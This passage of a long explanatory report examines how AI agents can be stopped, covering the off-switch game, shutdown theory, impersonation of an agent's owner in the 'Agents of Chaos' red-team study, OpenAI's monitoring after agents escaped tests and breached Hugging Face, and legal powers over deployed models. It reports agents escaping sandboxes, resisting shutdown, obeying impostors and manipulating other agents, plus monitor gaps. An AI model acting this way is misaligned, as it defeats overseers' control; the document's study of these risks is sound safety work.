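An attacker might also alter an ID in transit, invent one, or attach someone else's genuine ID to their own agent. Copied IDs are a particular problem for stop orders, because a rival could send spam under the shop's ID and get the shop's agents shut down. Digital signatures help, but people who run models on their own computers may have no deployer to issue an ID. A user can also break the link to an ancestor by copying an old conversation into a new session.

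IDs probably wouldn't have saved Hugging Face much time. The agents used other people's credentials and sent some of their traffic through unrelated websites, so an ID attached by OpenAI might never have reached Hugging Face. IDs seem better suited to an agent that malfunctions while using services in the normal way. They also depend on wide adoption, since an ID is useless to a service that can't read it. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* contrasts them with tools that let an operator intervene in or undo its own agents' actions, which help even if nobody else adopts them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still rates the infrastructure for detecting and remedying harmful behaviour by agents as less mature.

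### Thirty minutes to rule out a false alarm

OpenAI responded by making a pause the default when its staff are unsure. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), dated 18 August, describes monitoring software that examines a model's internal activity, reasoning and actions. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the monitors detecting something worrying. If the alert suggests a breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. They then have 30 minutes to establish conclusively that it is a false alarm, and if they can't, the company expects them to pause the activity.

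Under that rule, the responders on 27 June would have needed a reason to let the test continue. But the two periods add up to an hour, which starts only when the monitors detect something. In July the agents posted an average of more than 500 messages and files an hour on their board.

On 26 August, OpenAI said that it was building towards monitoring with tiered responses, in which severe cases would eventually trigger a fully autonomous shutdown. In its technical report of the same day, OpenAI said that it was also working on a way to end tests automatically if the people it pages don't respond within a short time. This resembles a lapsing permission, since the tests stop unless someone responds. Another planned tool would halt tests across the company by workload, type of agent or type of test, so responders could stop all of ExploitGym without listing its agents one by one.

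In early September, Reuters' *OpenAI Building 'Automated Shutdown' Capabilities For AI Tools, Letter To Lawmakers Says* (2026) reported that OpenAI had written to two members of Congress about its work on automated shutdown capabilities for AI tools. OpenAI had already described this work publicly (The Next Web, 2026).

OpenAI claims that its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That may be true, but the company had already used lessons from the incident to improve how its monitors detect this kind of behaviour. A test on the same incident is therefore weak evidence of how they would handle a different one.

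On 1 September, shortly before Astra's release, OpenAI said that it would also monitor customers' use of the model and automatically stop activity that may be unauthorised. It warned that the monitors would sometimes interrupt legitimate work. If a monitor pauses a task in ChatGPT or in Codex, the company's coding tool, it may ask the user to review the action and continue. If a business connects its own software to the model, the task would stop without that request. The furniture shop would therefore need to handle stops that nobody at the shop had ordered if it ran its agents on Astra.

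## Whose stop order should an AI system obey?

Revoking a key or ending a program stops an agent from outside, whatever the model generates in response. Many everyday stop orders are simpler: somebody types "stop" into the conversation, which works only if the model treats the message as an order. When it does work, this can be the cleanest way to stop an agent, because the conversation usually records what the agent has left half finished. But the model has to obey, and obey the right people. Some leading models have resisted shutdown in tests, though Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, doubts that this reveals much about how future systems would behave in a catastrophe.

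Theoretical work on shutdown is mostly about why a capable machine would accept a stop order at all, and much less about who gives the order. Most of its models contain exactly one human, whose right to press the button is taken for granted.

### When it pays to defer

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a game between a human and a robot whose only goal is to benefit the human. The robot is considering an action that is worth *U* to the human, but it doesn't know *U* exactly. It can act at once and bypass the off switch, or it can switch itself off, which is worth 0. It can also announce the action and wait for the human to either let it go ahead or switch it off.

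Suppose the furniture shop's agent is about to pay a batch of refunds. With probability 0.6 the refunds are legitimate and paying them is worth +10 to the shop, and with probability 0.4 they are fraudulent and paying them is worth −20. Paying at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the agent waits for a supervisor who can tell which case it is, she approves the legitimate batch and stops the fraudulent one, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 on average.

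In general, E[max(*U*, 0)] is at least max(E[*U*], 0), so a person who picks the better outcome in each case does at least as well, on average, as a machine that must make one choice for all cases. The robot therefore never gains by disabling its switch, as long as the human chooses correctly.

If the supervisor makes the wrong choice with probability *e* in either case, waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.4 × 20 × *e*, or 6 − 14*e*. That beats switching off only while *e* is below 6/14, or about 0.43. The agent can benefit from a supervisor who is wrong quite often, but only because the agent itself knows so little. With the same payoffs, the error rate it can tolerate falls quickly as it becomes more confident.

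| Chance that the refunds are legitimate | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting | Waiting is best while *e* is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | −2 | 6 − 14*e* | 43% |
| 0.90 | 7 | 9 − 11*e* | 18% |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 − 10.1*e* | 2% |

In the bottom row, an agent that is 99% sure should ignore a supervisor who is wrong one time in twenty. This is worrying because the arithmetic is the same when the agent's confidence is mistaken. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that an overconfident agent will be hard to correct. They also accept that deference has limits, and say, for example, that a driverless car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch.

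Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' own model of human error is more favourable than a fixed *e*. It assumes that people err mostly when little is at stake, so a supervisor would rarely approve a disastrous action. Even so, making the robot less certain has a drawback. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes a fine balance, in which a robot that is too certain has less reason to allow a stop and one that is too uncertain defers so much that it is hardly useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also point out that the human is the robot's only source of information about *U* in their game. A robot with another source might disable the switch, consult that source, and only then decide whether to stop.

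### Impostors and disagreements

In the game, the machine has a reason to defer to people who know something, whether or not they are entitled to decide. If the retailer's head of customer service is wrong half the time, waiting for her is worth 6 − 7 = −1, and the agent would do better to switch itself off than to ask her. It would do well to defer to a customer who happens to know which refunds are fraudulent, but a company could hardly run that way. Part of the point of giving someone stop authority is that she doesn't have to persuade the machine first, so the designer has to build that authority in separately.

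Someone who gives orders without authority may also be hostile. Suppose that one decision in ten comes from an impostor who always makes the wrong choice, and that the real supervisor never errs. Waiting is then worth 6 − 14 × 0.1 = 4.6. An agent that could recognise the impostor would switch itself off in those cases instead, and average 0.9 × 6 = 5.4. Checking who is giving the order would therefore be worth the difference, 0.8.

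Most of the danger comes from false approvals. In this example, an impostor who can only stop the agent can never push the value below 0, whereas one who can also approve payments can cost the shop 20 at a time. It therefore seems reasonable to demand less proof of identity for a stop than for permission to continue, but only if stopping does little harm. A stranger who halts the stock agent halfway through 900 records does real damage, and one who can do it every hour can keep the shop from purchasing at all. A sensible compromise might let almost anyone trigger a short pause that preserves the agent's state, but require proof of identity for a shutdown or a deletion.

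Legitimate issuers of stop orders can also disagree with each other. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues leave the case of a second human to future work, and later research on *assistance games* has taken it up. In an assistance game, a machine tries to benefit people, called its *principals*, whose preferences it has to learn from their behaviour. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020) studies a robot that serves several principals and maximises the sum of their payoffs.

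If refunds would cost the finance department 20 and earn the sales department 30 in goodwill, a robot that acts on the combined total of +10 pays them. It treats the finance director's "stop" as evidence about her losses rather than as a veto. She also has a motive to act as though the loss were 40, since that would make the total negative and stop the refunds.

An earlier paper, *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (2020), shows how hard it is to remove that motive. It extends a voting theorem by Gibbard to people who teach a robot by demonstration. When those people care mainly about what the robot does afterwards, the only rules that nobody can manipulate are those that allow just two possible outcomes, those that let one person choose, and lotteries between rules of these kinds.

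This result applies loosely to stop orders. If the only options are to stop or continue, a plain majority vote gives nobody a reason to lie. But the shop might also throttle the agent, disable its refund tool or suspend it until Monday. With those options added, people can again gain by exaggerating their preferences, unless one person decides. Fickinger and colleagues offer a solution for *collegial* settings, in which people earn enough of their reward through their own work that the work reveals what they want. That is unlikely to help someone who has a minute to halt a payment, so the practical lesson for emergencies is to decide beforehand whose order counts.

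### When other agents learn from a stop

In the off-switch game, a stop is evidence that the action was bad, and in a fleet that evidence can influence more agents than the issuer intended. Suppose all four hundred agents are 90% sure that a certain type of refund is legitimate, so each would pay it, for an expected value of 7. The supervisor, who is wrong one time in ten, stops agent 212 from paying one.

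She would correctly stop a fraudulent refund with probability 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, and wrongly stop a legitimate one with probability 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, so after her order the chance of fraud is 50%. Paying is now worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 20 = −5, so any copy that learns of the order and faces the same choice should also halt. This is useful if the copies share the fault. But if she stopped agent 212 because of something peculiar to one customer, the other agents halt unnecessarily, because they reasoned correctly from an order that gave no reason. A stop order to an agent should therefore state its scope and, where possible, its cause.

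*Reinforcement learning*, in which an agent learns by trial and error from numerical rewards, raises a different problem. If operators often interrupt the agent in some situation, it may learn to avoid that situation, or to avoid being interrupted. In 2016 Laurent Orseau, of Google DeepMind, and Stuart Armstrong, of Oxford, defined a *safely interruptible* agent as one that eventually learns an equally good policy whether or not anyone interrupts it during training. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) describes their work.

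In that scheme, an interrupted agent switches to a separate "interruption policy" with a probability that rises towards 1 during training. It has to rise slowly enough for the agent to keep trying every action. Q-learning, a standard method, meets the definition under those conditions. It updates its estimate of an action's value using the best available next action, whether or not an interruption prevented the agent from taking it. A related method, SARSA, uses the next action the agent actually takes, so interruptions distort what it learns unless the designer modifies the method.

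El Mhamdi and colleagues show why this guarantee fails for several agents that learn separately. They imagine two self-driving cars on a narrow road. Adam, in front, sometimes takes over and brakes. Bob, behind him, never intervenes. Adam doesn't brake when Bob's car is close, because he fears a collision. Both cars earn rewards for speed, so Bob's car learns to follow too closely, despite a small penalty, because that keeps Adam from braking. Adam's brake still works, but he is afraid to use it when Bob's car is close, even if there is snow on the road.

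The proof uses a smaller game, in which two agents earn a reward of 1 if they choose the same number, 0 or 1, and nothing otherwise. If agent B currently favours 1 and tries a random number with probability ε, agent A has a probability of ε/2 of earning the reward when it chooses 0. If an operator interrupts B with probability θ and forces it to play 1, that probability drops to (ε/2)(1 − θ). With ε = 0.1 and θ = 0.5, it falls from 5% to 2.5%. Agent A can't see what B did or why, so it learns that 0 is a poor choice, even though B's operator caused the drop.

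If every agent can observe all the others' actions, the problem disappears for learning rules such as Q-learning. For other cases, El Mhamdi and colleagues propose sending every agent a signal at each step showing whether any agent has been interrupted, and having the agents discard what they experienced during interrupted steps. This restores the guarantee under some technical conditions.

These proofs cover agents that store their estimates in simple tables, and El Mhamdi and colleagues leave neural networks to later work. The furniture shop's agents also don't update their weights during a conversation. But a developer might later train on records of those conversations, so marking the ones that somebody interrupted would be a sensible precaution.

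Safe interruptibility is also unusual in that it doesn't matter who gives the stop order. The definition has to hold for any pattern of interruptions, including a malicious one. If Adam were braking to teach Bob's car bad habits, a safely interruptible system would not learn them. It would still stop every time he braked, so an impostor could not corrupt what the agents learn but could still disrupt their work.

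### The button in the shutdown problem

When Nate Soares and colleagues set out the wider problem in 2015, they wanted agents that tolerate or assist their *programmers'* attempts to alter them or turn them off. The philosopher Elliott Thornley's later version, which Thorstad examines in detail, doesn't specify who presses the button. Thornley's *shutdown problem* is to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise pursues its goals competently.

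In his model, the button has some chance of being pressed if the agent leaves it alone, and the agent can lower or raise that chance. Suppose the chance is 50% if the agent does nothing, 10% if it interferes and 90% if it tries to get the button pressed, and that carrying on is worth 6 to the agent and being shut down is worth 0. Doing nothing then has an expected value of 3, interfering 5.4 and trying to get the button pressed 0.6, so the agent interferes. If being shut down were the better outcome, the same reasoning would lead it to try to get the button pressed.

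Thornley proves that this follows from six assumptions about rational preference. An agent that didn't care whether the button was pressed would be an exception, but it would have to stay indifferent across a great many situations. A second theorem shows that an agent that discriminates between outcomes well enough to be useful will often prefer one state of the button to the other.

One of the six assumptions seems much easier to reject than the others. Thornley supposes that the agent doesn't care whether it has tampered with the button, only what happens as a result. Thorstad responds with the example of his dog, which picks up something disgusting on a walk and would rather eat it, but drops it when told to. An agent's general preferences can differ from its preferences once somebody has asked it to stop.

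Thorstad also replaces the button with a shutdown *request*, limits the problem to specified circumstances, and removes the ban on encouraging a shutdown, since an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe perhaps ought to encourage one. A request is a better model of a typed "stop" than a button is, but neither version specifies who presses the button or makes the request. *Human Control* (2023) also leaves this open, modelling a single yes-or-no instruction from one human. Its model does usefully separate the agent's decision to obey from whether the system has actually shut down, and it counts any subagents as part of the system.

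Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, argue that an order to stop needs absolute priority over every task. In their view, a bonus for obeying is not enough, because a long enough list of tasks will outweigh any finite bonus. Suppose an agent scores 1,000 points for complying with the current order, whether that is "stop" or "stay on", and 10 points for each refund it completes. With 101 refunds outstanding, it would earn 1,010 points by ignoring a stop order. An infinite bonus doesn't work either, because infinity plus 10 equals infinity plus 20, so the agent could no longer tell a good way of complying from a bad one.

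One solution is for the agent to compare its options first on whether they comply with the stop order, and to consider the value of the task only to break ties. The task can then never be valuable enough to outweigh a stop order, and the agent remains useful while nobody wants it stopped.

They would rather build this ranking in than have the machine learn it from examples of human choices. If the examples don't record whether the human had ordered a stop, the machine learns only what people preferred most often. It may then always resist shutdown or always seek it.

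An order to stop is probably better suited to absolute priority than most other commands are. Benavoli and colleagues point out that a strict ban on killing might forbid a robot to drive at all, since every journey carries some risk, while "shut down when told" is fairly clear. They add that the system must be in a setting where it can stop safely, as when a qualified pilot takes over from an autopilot.

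The weak point in Benavoli and colleagues' model is the stop signal. They assume a single human whose commands always arrive intact, and who may misjudge the task but is never wrong to order a stop. The model doesn't specify what the machine should do if one person says "stop" and another says "stay on", and they leave settings with several humans and several machines to future work. The machine would also give a forged command absolute priority, so checking where stop orders come from matters more the more completely a machine obeys them.

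Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, proposes letting an AI system shut itself down. Shutdown would be the system's main goal, with useful work as its second choice. The system would run inside two nested *sandboxes* (closed software environments). The outer one would be as strong as its builders can make it, and the inner one would be deliberately weak, with a simple shutdown button outside it. A system with dangerous abilities would break out of the inner sandbox and switch itself off, while a weaker one would keep working because it could not reach the button. Builders worried that the system might gain free access to the web, for example, could set up a public web page that shuts it down as soon as it visits.

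Conitzer offers an informal proof that this would prevent anyone from ever creating a dangerous system, and he is open about how much it assumes. The proof requires that every dangerous ability come with an easier way to reach the button, and that developers test weaker systems before stronger ones, with no sudden jumps. It also requires that the system press the button at once and that people then stop building stronger systems. The last assumption looks the weakest, since Conitzer himself expects people to be tempted to strengthen the inner sandbox and try again.

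His design also deliberately breaks Thornley's rule against causing a shutdown. It is a safeguard for cases where a machine has become too capable for people to judge, or where people judge it correctly but are reluctant to give up its benefits. It does not help the head buyer who wants her purchasing agent to stop at two o'clock, because the system's own ability, not her order, triggers the shutdown.

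When a system runs as many copies, one copy shutting itself down could lead healthy copies to be shut down too. Under some theories of rational choice, an agent should act as it would want similar agents to act. A copy about to shut itself down might therefore pause to help other copies do the same, since it would want their help in its own position. Conitzer suggests defining the goal as shutting down without help from other AIs, which he thinks might be enough to prevent this.

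### Ranks on paper

Developers have written their own rankings of whom their models should trust. The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models gives most trust to Anthropic, less to *operators* (businesses such as the retailer) and less again to users, though the order is not rigid. It asks Claude not to undermine legitimate human efforts to correct it or shut it down. If Claude has strong evidence that someone has stolen its weights, or that someone at Anthropic is training it without authorisation, the constitution says it should withdraw its help and become passive, but still not resist being shut down.

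The late 2025 editions of OpenAI's Model Spec have a stricter chain of command that runs from OpenAI's own rules through developers to users. They bar a model from making it a goal to evade shutdown, and by default give no authority to instructions in quoted text or tool output.

Anthropic's rule for stolen weights treats stop orders differently from other orders, which seems right. A thief should get no work out of the model, but if he switches off his stolen copy, its rightful owner loses nothing. It would be risky to let an unauthorised person stop an agent in the middle of a customer's work. A ranking of whose stop orders to obey also helps only if the agent can tell which rank a message comes from.

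### A stranger with the owner's name

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) set up six agents on OpenClaw, free software that connects a model to email, chat and its own computer. They invited twenty researchers to try to break the agents over two weeks. Each agent had an *owner*, the person who configured it and controlled the machine it ran on.

An agent called Ash ran on the model Kimi K2.5 and belonged to a man named Chris. A researcher with no authority over Ash changed their display name on the chat service Discord to "Chris". In a channel where the two had already talked, Ash refused to cooperate, because a Discord account keeps the same ID number when its display name changes. The researcher then opened a new private channel under the same false name. Ash had no record there of its earlier suspicions, so it judged by the name and the tone of the messages and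 accepted the researcher as its owner.

According to the case summary, Ash complied with a system shutdown. The caption to the published screenshot describes Ash only beginning to prepare one, so it isn't certain that the machine shut down. On the stranger's instructions, Ash also deleted the files that held its memory, tool settings and description of its own character, changed its name, and reassigned administrative access.

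The last step turned a false stop into a takeover, because the agent could rewrite the files that specified whom it should obey. Chris still controlled the virtual machine, so he could presumably have switched Ash off from outside. But any order he sent through the chat would have reached an agent now instructed to treat someone else as its administrator.

Shapira and colleagues collected single cases, which can't establish a failure rate, and several researchers had tried and failed to impersonate the owner before one succeeded. But two other episodes with the same agent suggest that a false name isn't necessary.

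In one case, Ash had breached someone's privacy, and a researcher used this grievance to demand ever larger amends until Ash spent more than an hour promising to leave the server. Chris then told Ash that the server was its own and that it should kick out anyone who wanted it gone, and Ash immediately agreed to stay. Ash had refused one of the researcher's demands, to delete its memory file completely, but in the impersonation case it deleted its files for someone it took to be the owner. The claim of ownership therefore appears to have mattered more than the content of the request, though the two conversations also differed in other ways.

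In the other episode, a researcher persuaded Ash to help write a "constitution" for the chat server and to keep a link to it in its memory. The researcher could still edit the document, and later added a holiday called "Agents' Security Test Day", on which Ash was to get other agents to shut down. When reminded of the date, Ash sent an agent called Flux a manipulative email to get it to shut down. Shapira and colleagues describe only an attempt. If it had succeeded, Flux would have shut down because of an email from another agent, which was following a document that a stranger had edited, and neither agent's owner would have ordered the shutdown.

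Shapira and colleagues propose a partial fix for Discord by putting the owner's permanent ID number beside the name in the agent's instructions. Agents that work across email, chat and other services may have no such number to check, so a cryptographic signature or a second proof of identity would be safer for them. It would be safer still if the agent program, rather than the model, verified the signature and kept the list of authorised people in a file the agent can't edit.

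Strict checks can also block a legitimate stop order. If the head buyer has left her security key at home, an agent that ignores unsigned orders will keep buying lamps after she tells it to stop. Preventing this requires either an agent that pauses when anyone asks while it checks their authority, or a control outside the model that works without the agent's cooperation.

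## How far does a company's power to stop a system reach?

A control outside the model has to belong to somebody. In the furniture shop's case, four parties hold different controls: the model's developer, the retailer that deploys it, the cloud companies that host the computers, and the customers in the chat window. Each can stop part of the system without asking the others, but they have different rights to do so, and different people bear the consequences.

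### Developer, retailer, host and customer

A developer can refuse one account's requests or withdraw its model from everybody. Its right to do this comes mainly from its terms of service, which commonly let a supplier suspend a customer that breaks the usage policy. Suspending a retailer that uses the model to handle refunds harms the retailer's staff and the people waiting for refunds, most of whom have done nothing wrong.

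The law occasionally turns that right into a duty. Under California's AI Transparency Act, according to Perez, a developer must revoke a business's licence within 96 hours of learning that the business has altered the system so that it can no longer label its output as AI-made. The business must then stop using the system, but other licensees can continue. The state's attorney general or a local government lawyer can sue to make the business stop.

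The retailer controls its program, credentials and network, and needs nobody's permission to switch off its agents. Switching them off mostly harms its own work, and it may not know in advance how much of that work depends on the model. US government agencies were in this position in February 2026, when President Donald Trump ordered them all to stop using Anthropic's products. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, describes their responses. The personnel office blocked access at once, leaders at the homeland security department called for firewall blocks, and the nuclear security agency told its teams to pause work that used Anthropic's models. Three days after the President's order, the health department was still telling employees to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives".

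The cloud company that hosts a system can suspend an account or switch off machines, usually under a contract that forbids illegal or harmful use. But it rarely sees what a model generates, so it depends on someone else to notice trouble. It also deals only with whoever rents the machines. If that is the developer, the host has no contract with the retailer, and cutting off the developer would hurt all the developer's customers.

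The customer can close the chat or ask her own bank to block a payment, but she has almost no control beyond her own conversation. Under the EU's AI Act she may complain to a supervisory authority about an infringement, though Perez points out that the authority only has to take the complaint into account. Someone who runs downloaded weights at home has much more control, because they are the deployer, host and user at once.

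The retailer, the developer and the developer's host can each disable the retailer's account, so a stop remains possible if one of them fails to act. This overlap doesn't extend to outside agents that the retailer's agent works with. Suppose the retailer's agent has asked an agent on a courier's platform to chase late deliveries, and the courier uses another developer's model. The first developer can't stop the courier's agent. The retailer can cancel any credentials it has handed over, but the courier's own remain valid. A complete stop would require at least the retailer and the courier to act.

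Perez finds no law that obliges companies sharing a deployment to help one another stop it. He compares the situation with the Conficker worm, malicious software that began spreading in November 2008. Antivirus firms, domain-name registries and internet service providers contained it by cooperating voluntarily. One participant recalled that the coalition "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do".

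The services that an agent visits can also try to block it, but they may not have the right to. When LinkedIn blocked hiQ, a company that used software to collect data from its pages, hiQ obtained a court order against the block. LinkedIn won more than five years after the dispute began, based on the wording of its user agreement. Perez expects arguments about blocking AI agents to start from cases like this one.

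### Two duties in the EU AI Act

The AI Act gives providers and deployers of high-risk systems separate duties, which, like Article 14, will not apply before December 2027. Under Article 20, a provider that has reason to think its system breaches the Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate, and inform distributors and deployers, among others. If the provider learns that the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must also investigate the cause and tell the authorities. Under Article 26(5), a deployer must suspend a risky system and inform the provider or distributor and the supervisory authority.

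Suppose 200 employers use the same recruitment software, and one of them discovers that it marks down applicants who have taken parental leave. That employer must suspend its use of the software and report the problem. The other 199 may keep using it until they have reason to suspect the same risk or the provider acts, and the first employer can't force the provider to act. The first employer may also have been lucky to find the fault, since deployers monitor a system based on the provider's instructions.

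Perez complains that the Act sets the order in which the parties inform one another but not the order in which they act, and that it doesn't require anyone to confirm that the system has stopped running. This seems fair, although one employer's report at least gives the provider a reason to look into the other 199.

Under Article 25, one company can have the duty to stop a system while another has the means to do it. If a consultancy puts its own brand on the recruitment software, or changes it substantially, the consultancy becomes the provider. The original company is no longer the provider of that system, though it may still run the model behind it. It owes the consultancy cooperation, information and reasonable technical access, but the Act ties these mainly to proving that the software meets the rules. The consultancy would then have the duty to disable the software but might have to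 ask the original company to do it, so a careful consultancy would cover this in the contract.

### Copies that the developer no longer controls

SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have required developers of the largest AI models to be able "to promptly enact a full shutdown". This meant stopping a model's training, its operation, and the operation of its derivatives (copies and modified versions). The requirement covered only models and derivatives that the developer controlled. Developers would also have had to state in advance when they would shut a model down, and to consider whether doing so might disrupt critical infrastructure.

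The limit was sensible, since nobody can switch off a machine they can't reach, but it left out several of the copies that people worry about most. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download them. A model with 70 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes, which a one-gigabit-per-second connection can copy in about 19 minutes. Removing the file the next day only ends downloads from that site. The developer can revoke the licence, but this helps only against users it can identify and sue. People also retrain published models for their own purposes, and Perez notes that further training can make a derivative hard to recognise. None of the forty laws, standards and company policies he surveyed targets the websites that distribute models.

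A retailer that runs a copy of the weights on its own server keeps its service if the developer goes bankrupt or raises its prices, and it can stop that copy completely. But nobody can stop all the copies at once.

A stolen copy is just as hard to reach, and the developer has no contract with the thief. SB 1047 partly addressed this with a separate duty for operators of *computing clusters*, large groups of linked computers. If a customer rented enough computing power to train a model of the size the bill covered, the operator would have needed the ability to shut down whatever that customer was using to train or run models. The operator could therefore have stopped a stolen copy that the developer couldn't reach. But running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so a thief who only wanted to run one could probably have rented less and stayed outside the rule.

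Contracts can restrict a developer even where it has full technical control. If the developer guarantees a bank 99.9% availability, the service can be offline for only about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. A one-hour precautionary stop would therefore breach the contract unless it makes an exception for safety. The penalty is often only a discount on the next bill, but the engineer on duty may still hesitate. The parties can avoid this hesitation by agreeing beforehand who may suspend the service, for what reasons and with how much notice.

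### Could Anthropic switch off the Pentagon's copy?

Most of these limits came up in the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, which the US government now calls the Department of War. The Pentagon had been using Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, since March 2025, on platforms belonging to Anthropic's partners. Anthropic's terms barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses", and the company agreed to drop most of its restrictions but not those two.

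On 24 February 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept his terms. If it refused, he would label it a *supply chain risk* and shut it out of defence work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to keep supplying Claude, without the restrictions. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused. He wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) that the military used Claude extensively for work such as intelligence analysis. Losing it suddenly would therefore have mattered. The Pentagon applied the label in early March.

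Part of its justification was that Anthropic might halt the model. Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating the contract, wrote in a memo of 2 March that the company could "attempt to disable" Claude or change its behaviour during military operations. In a declaration to the court on 17 March, he called it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter the model or shut it off.

Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company told an appeals court it can neither see nor control a model once the Pentagon has deployed it. The government did not rebut evidence before Judge Rita Lin in California that Anthropic cannot "access, alter, or shut down" a model after handing it over. The company also cannot read the Pentagon's prompts or patch the model like ordinary software. It has to train a complete replacement, which cloud companies and the Pentagon test before anyone uses it.

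A week after his first declaration, Michael filed another that dropped the shut-off claim and discussed only the risk from updates. The government's lawyers later told the court that the Pentagon's "true concern" was the risk that Anthropic would deliver a deliberately "poisoned" new version, not real-time access.

Anthropic could not have halted a copy already running in the Pentagon's systems. It could decline to supply the next version, and it could train a model before delivery to refuse certain tasks. A trained refusal works like a partial stop the supplier sets in advance, and it can block users it was not meant to block. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial Claude, which refused some of the agency's requests until Anthropic and its partners dealt with the problem.

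Two courts reached opposite results under different laws. Anthropic (2026) explains in its appeal brief that the Pentagon made two designations under separate statutes. On 27 August Judge Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled against the first. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, and had no articulable basis for suspecting that the company would commit sabotage.

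The appeals court in Washington was more sympathetic to the Pentagon from the start. It declined to block the designation while the case went on, and described the harm to Anthropic as "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that at a hearing in May, two of the three judges suggested that the unpredictability of AI and the government's distrust of the supplier were enough to justify the designation.

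On 25 September the same two judges upheld the supply chain risk label, with Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissenting. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to keep it from doing work the Pentagon considered authorised. The majority noted that Anthropic admits it builds restrictions into Claude. The judges had no reason to doubt Anthropic's good intentions, but held that the legal test depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

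The rulings conflict less than they seem to. Judge Lin looked for a reason to expect covert sabotage and found none. The appeals judges thought a supplier that openly restricts its model could be a risk to a customer that wants no restrictions, whatever the supplier's motives. As far as the reported reasoning goes, neither ruling depends on the supplier having a remote off switch.

Whether Anthropic would have had the *right* to interfere is a separate question, which stayed largely hypothetical because the company lacked the means. Its usage policy was "a purely contractual limit", so if the Pentagon had broken it, the company could presumably have sued or ended the arrangement. Michael also objected to what he considered an approval role in operations. He said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to one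 of the two bans. Judge Lin described the same remark as an offer to permit exceptions. Both readings are partly right, because a commander would rather have an exception by telephone than none, but she would still have to wait for the company to answer.

The Pentagon had the right and the means to stop Claude on its own systems. It gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, even though Michael had called them an unacceptable threat. Hegseth had also announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic", but the government later conceded that no statute allowed this.

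The Justice Department told Judge Lin's court that the designation before her would let contractors keep using Claude for other work and even, under a general licence, to write software for national security systems (Wiley, *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*). Amodei (2026) had also read the Pentagon's letter narrowly in *Where things stand with the Department of War* on 5 March. But more than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic in alarm, and one partner switched to a competitor's model for a Food and Drug Administration contract unrelated to weapons.

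### Stopping an activity and keeping the product

Developers have the most control over models they haven't yet released, and they tend to stop one activity involving such a model and let the rest continue. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the "Critical" level for cyberattack ability in its safety policy. By Perez's account, OpenAI paused only the internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security controls, moved the model into isolated test environments, and continued developing it.

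OpenAI announced a broader pause on 18 August. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, linked it to an unreleased model's escape from its test environment and reported that the company was shifting resources to safety. OpenAI said it had paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning meant to prepare its latest models for release, and had delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Customers kept the models they already had, and Astra's release began within a week of that date.

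A third, broader pause ran from 20 September to 1 October, after an internal research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models, NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* reports. The company also stopped running them with tools, a category it said it defined broadly.

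Some agents must have kept running during OpenAI's 11-day pause in training, because the company used teams of them to attack its own research environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the agents found unknown flaws through which they could escape, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws, tightened its network restrictions and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems. It then resumed training and internal use of the models, but barred internet access during training.

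OpenAI decided for itself when to stop and when its repairs were good enough to restart. Outside checks have been incomplete. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research reported several new vulnerabilities they had found in a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. One of them could have let agents take hundreds of actions without being monitored. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had patched everything that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

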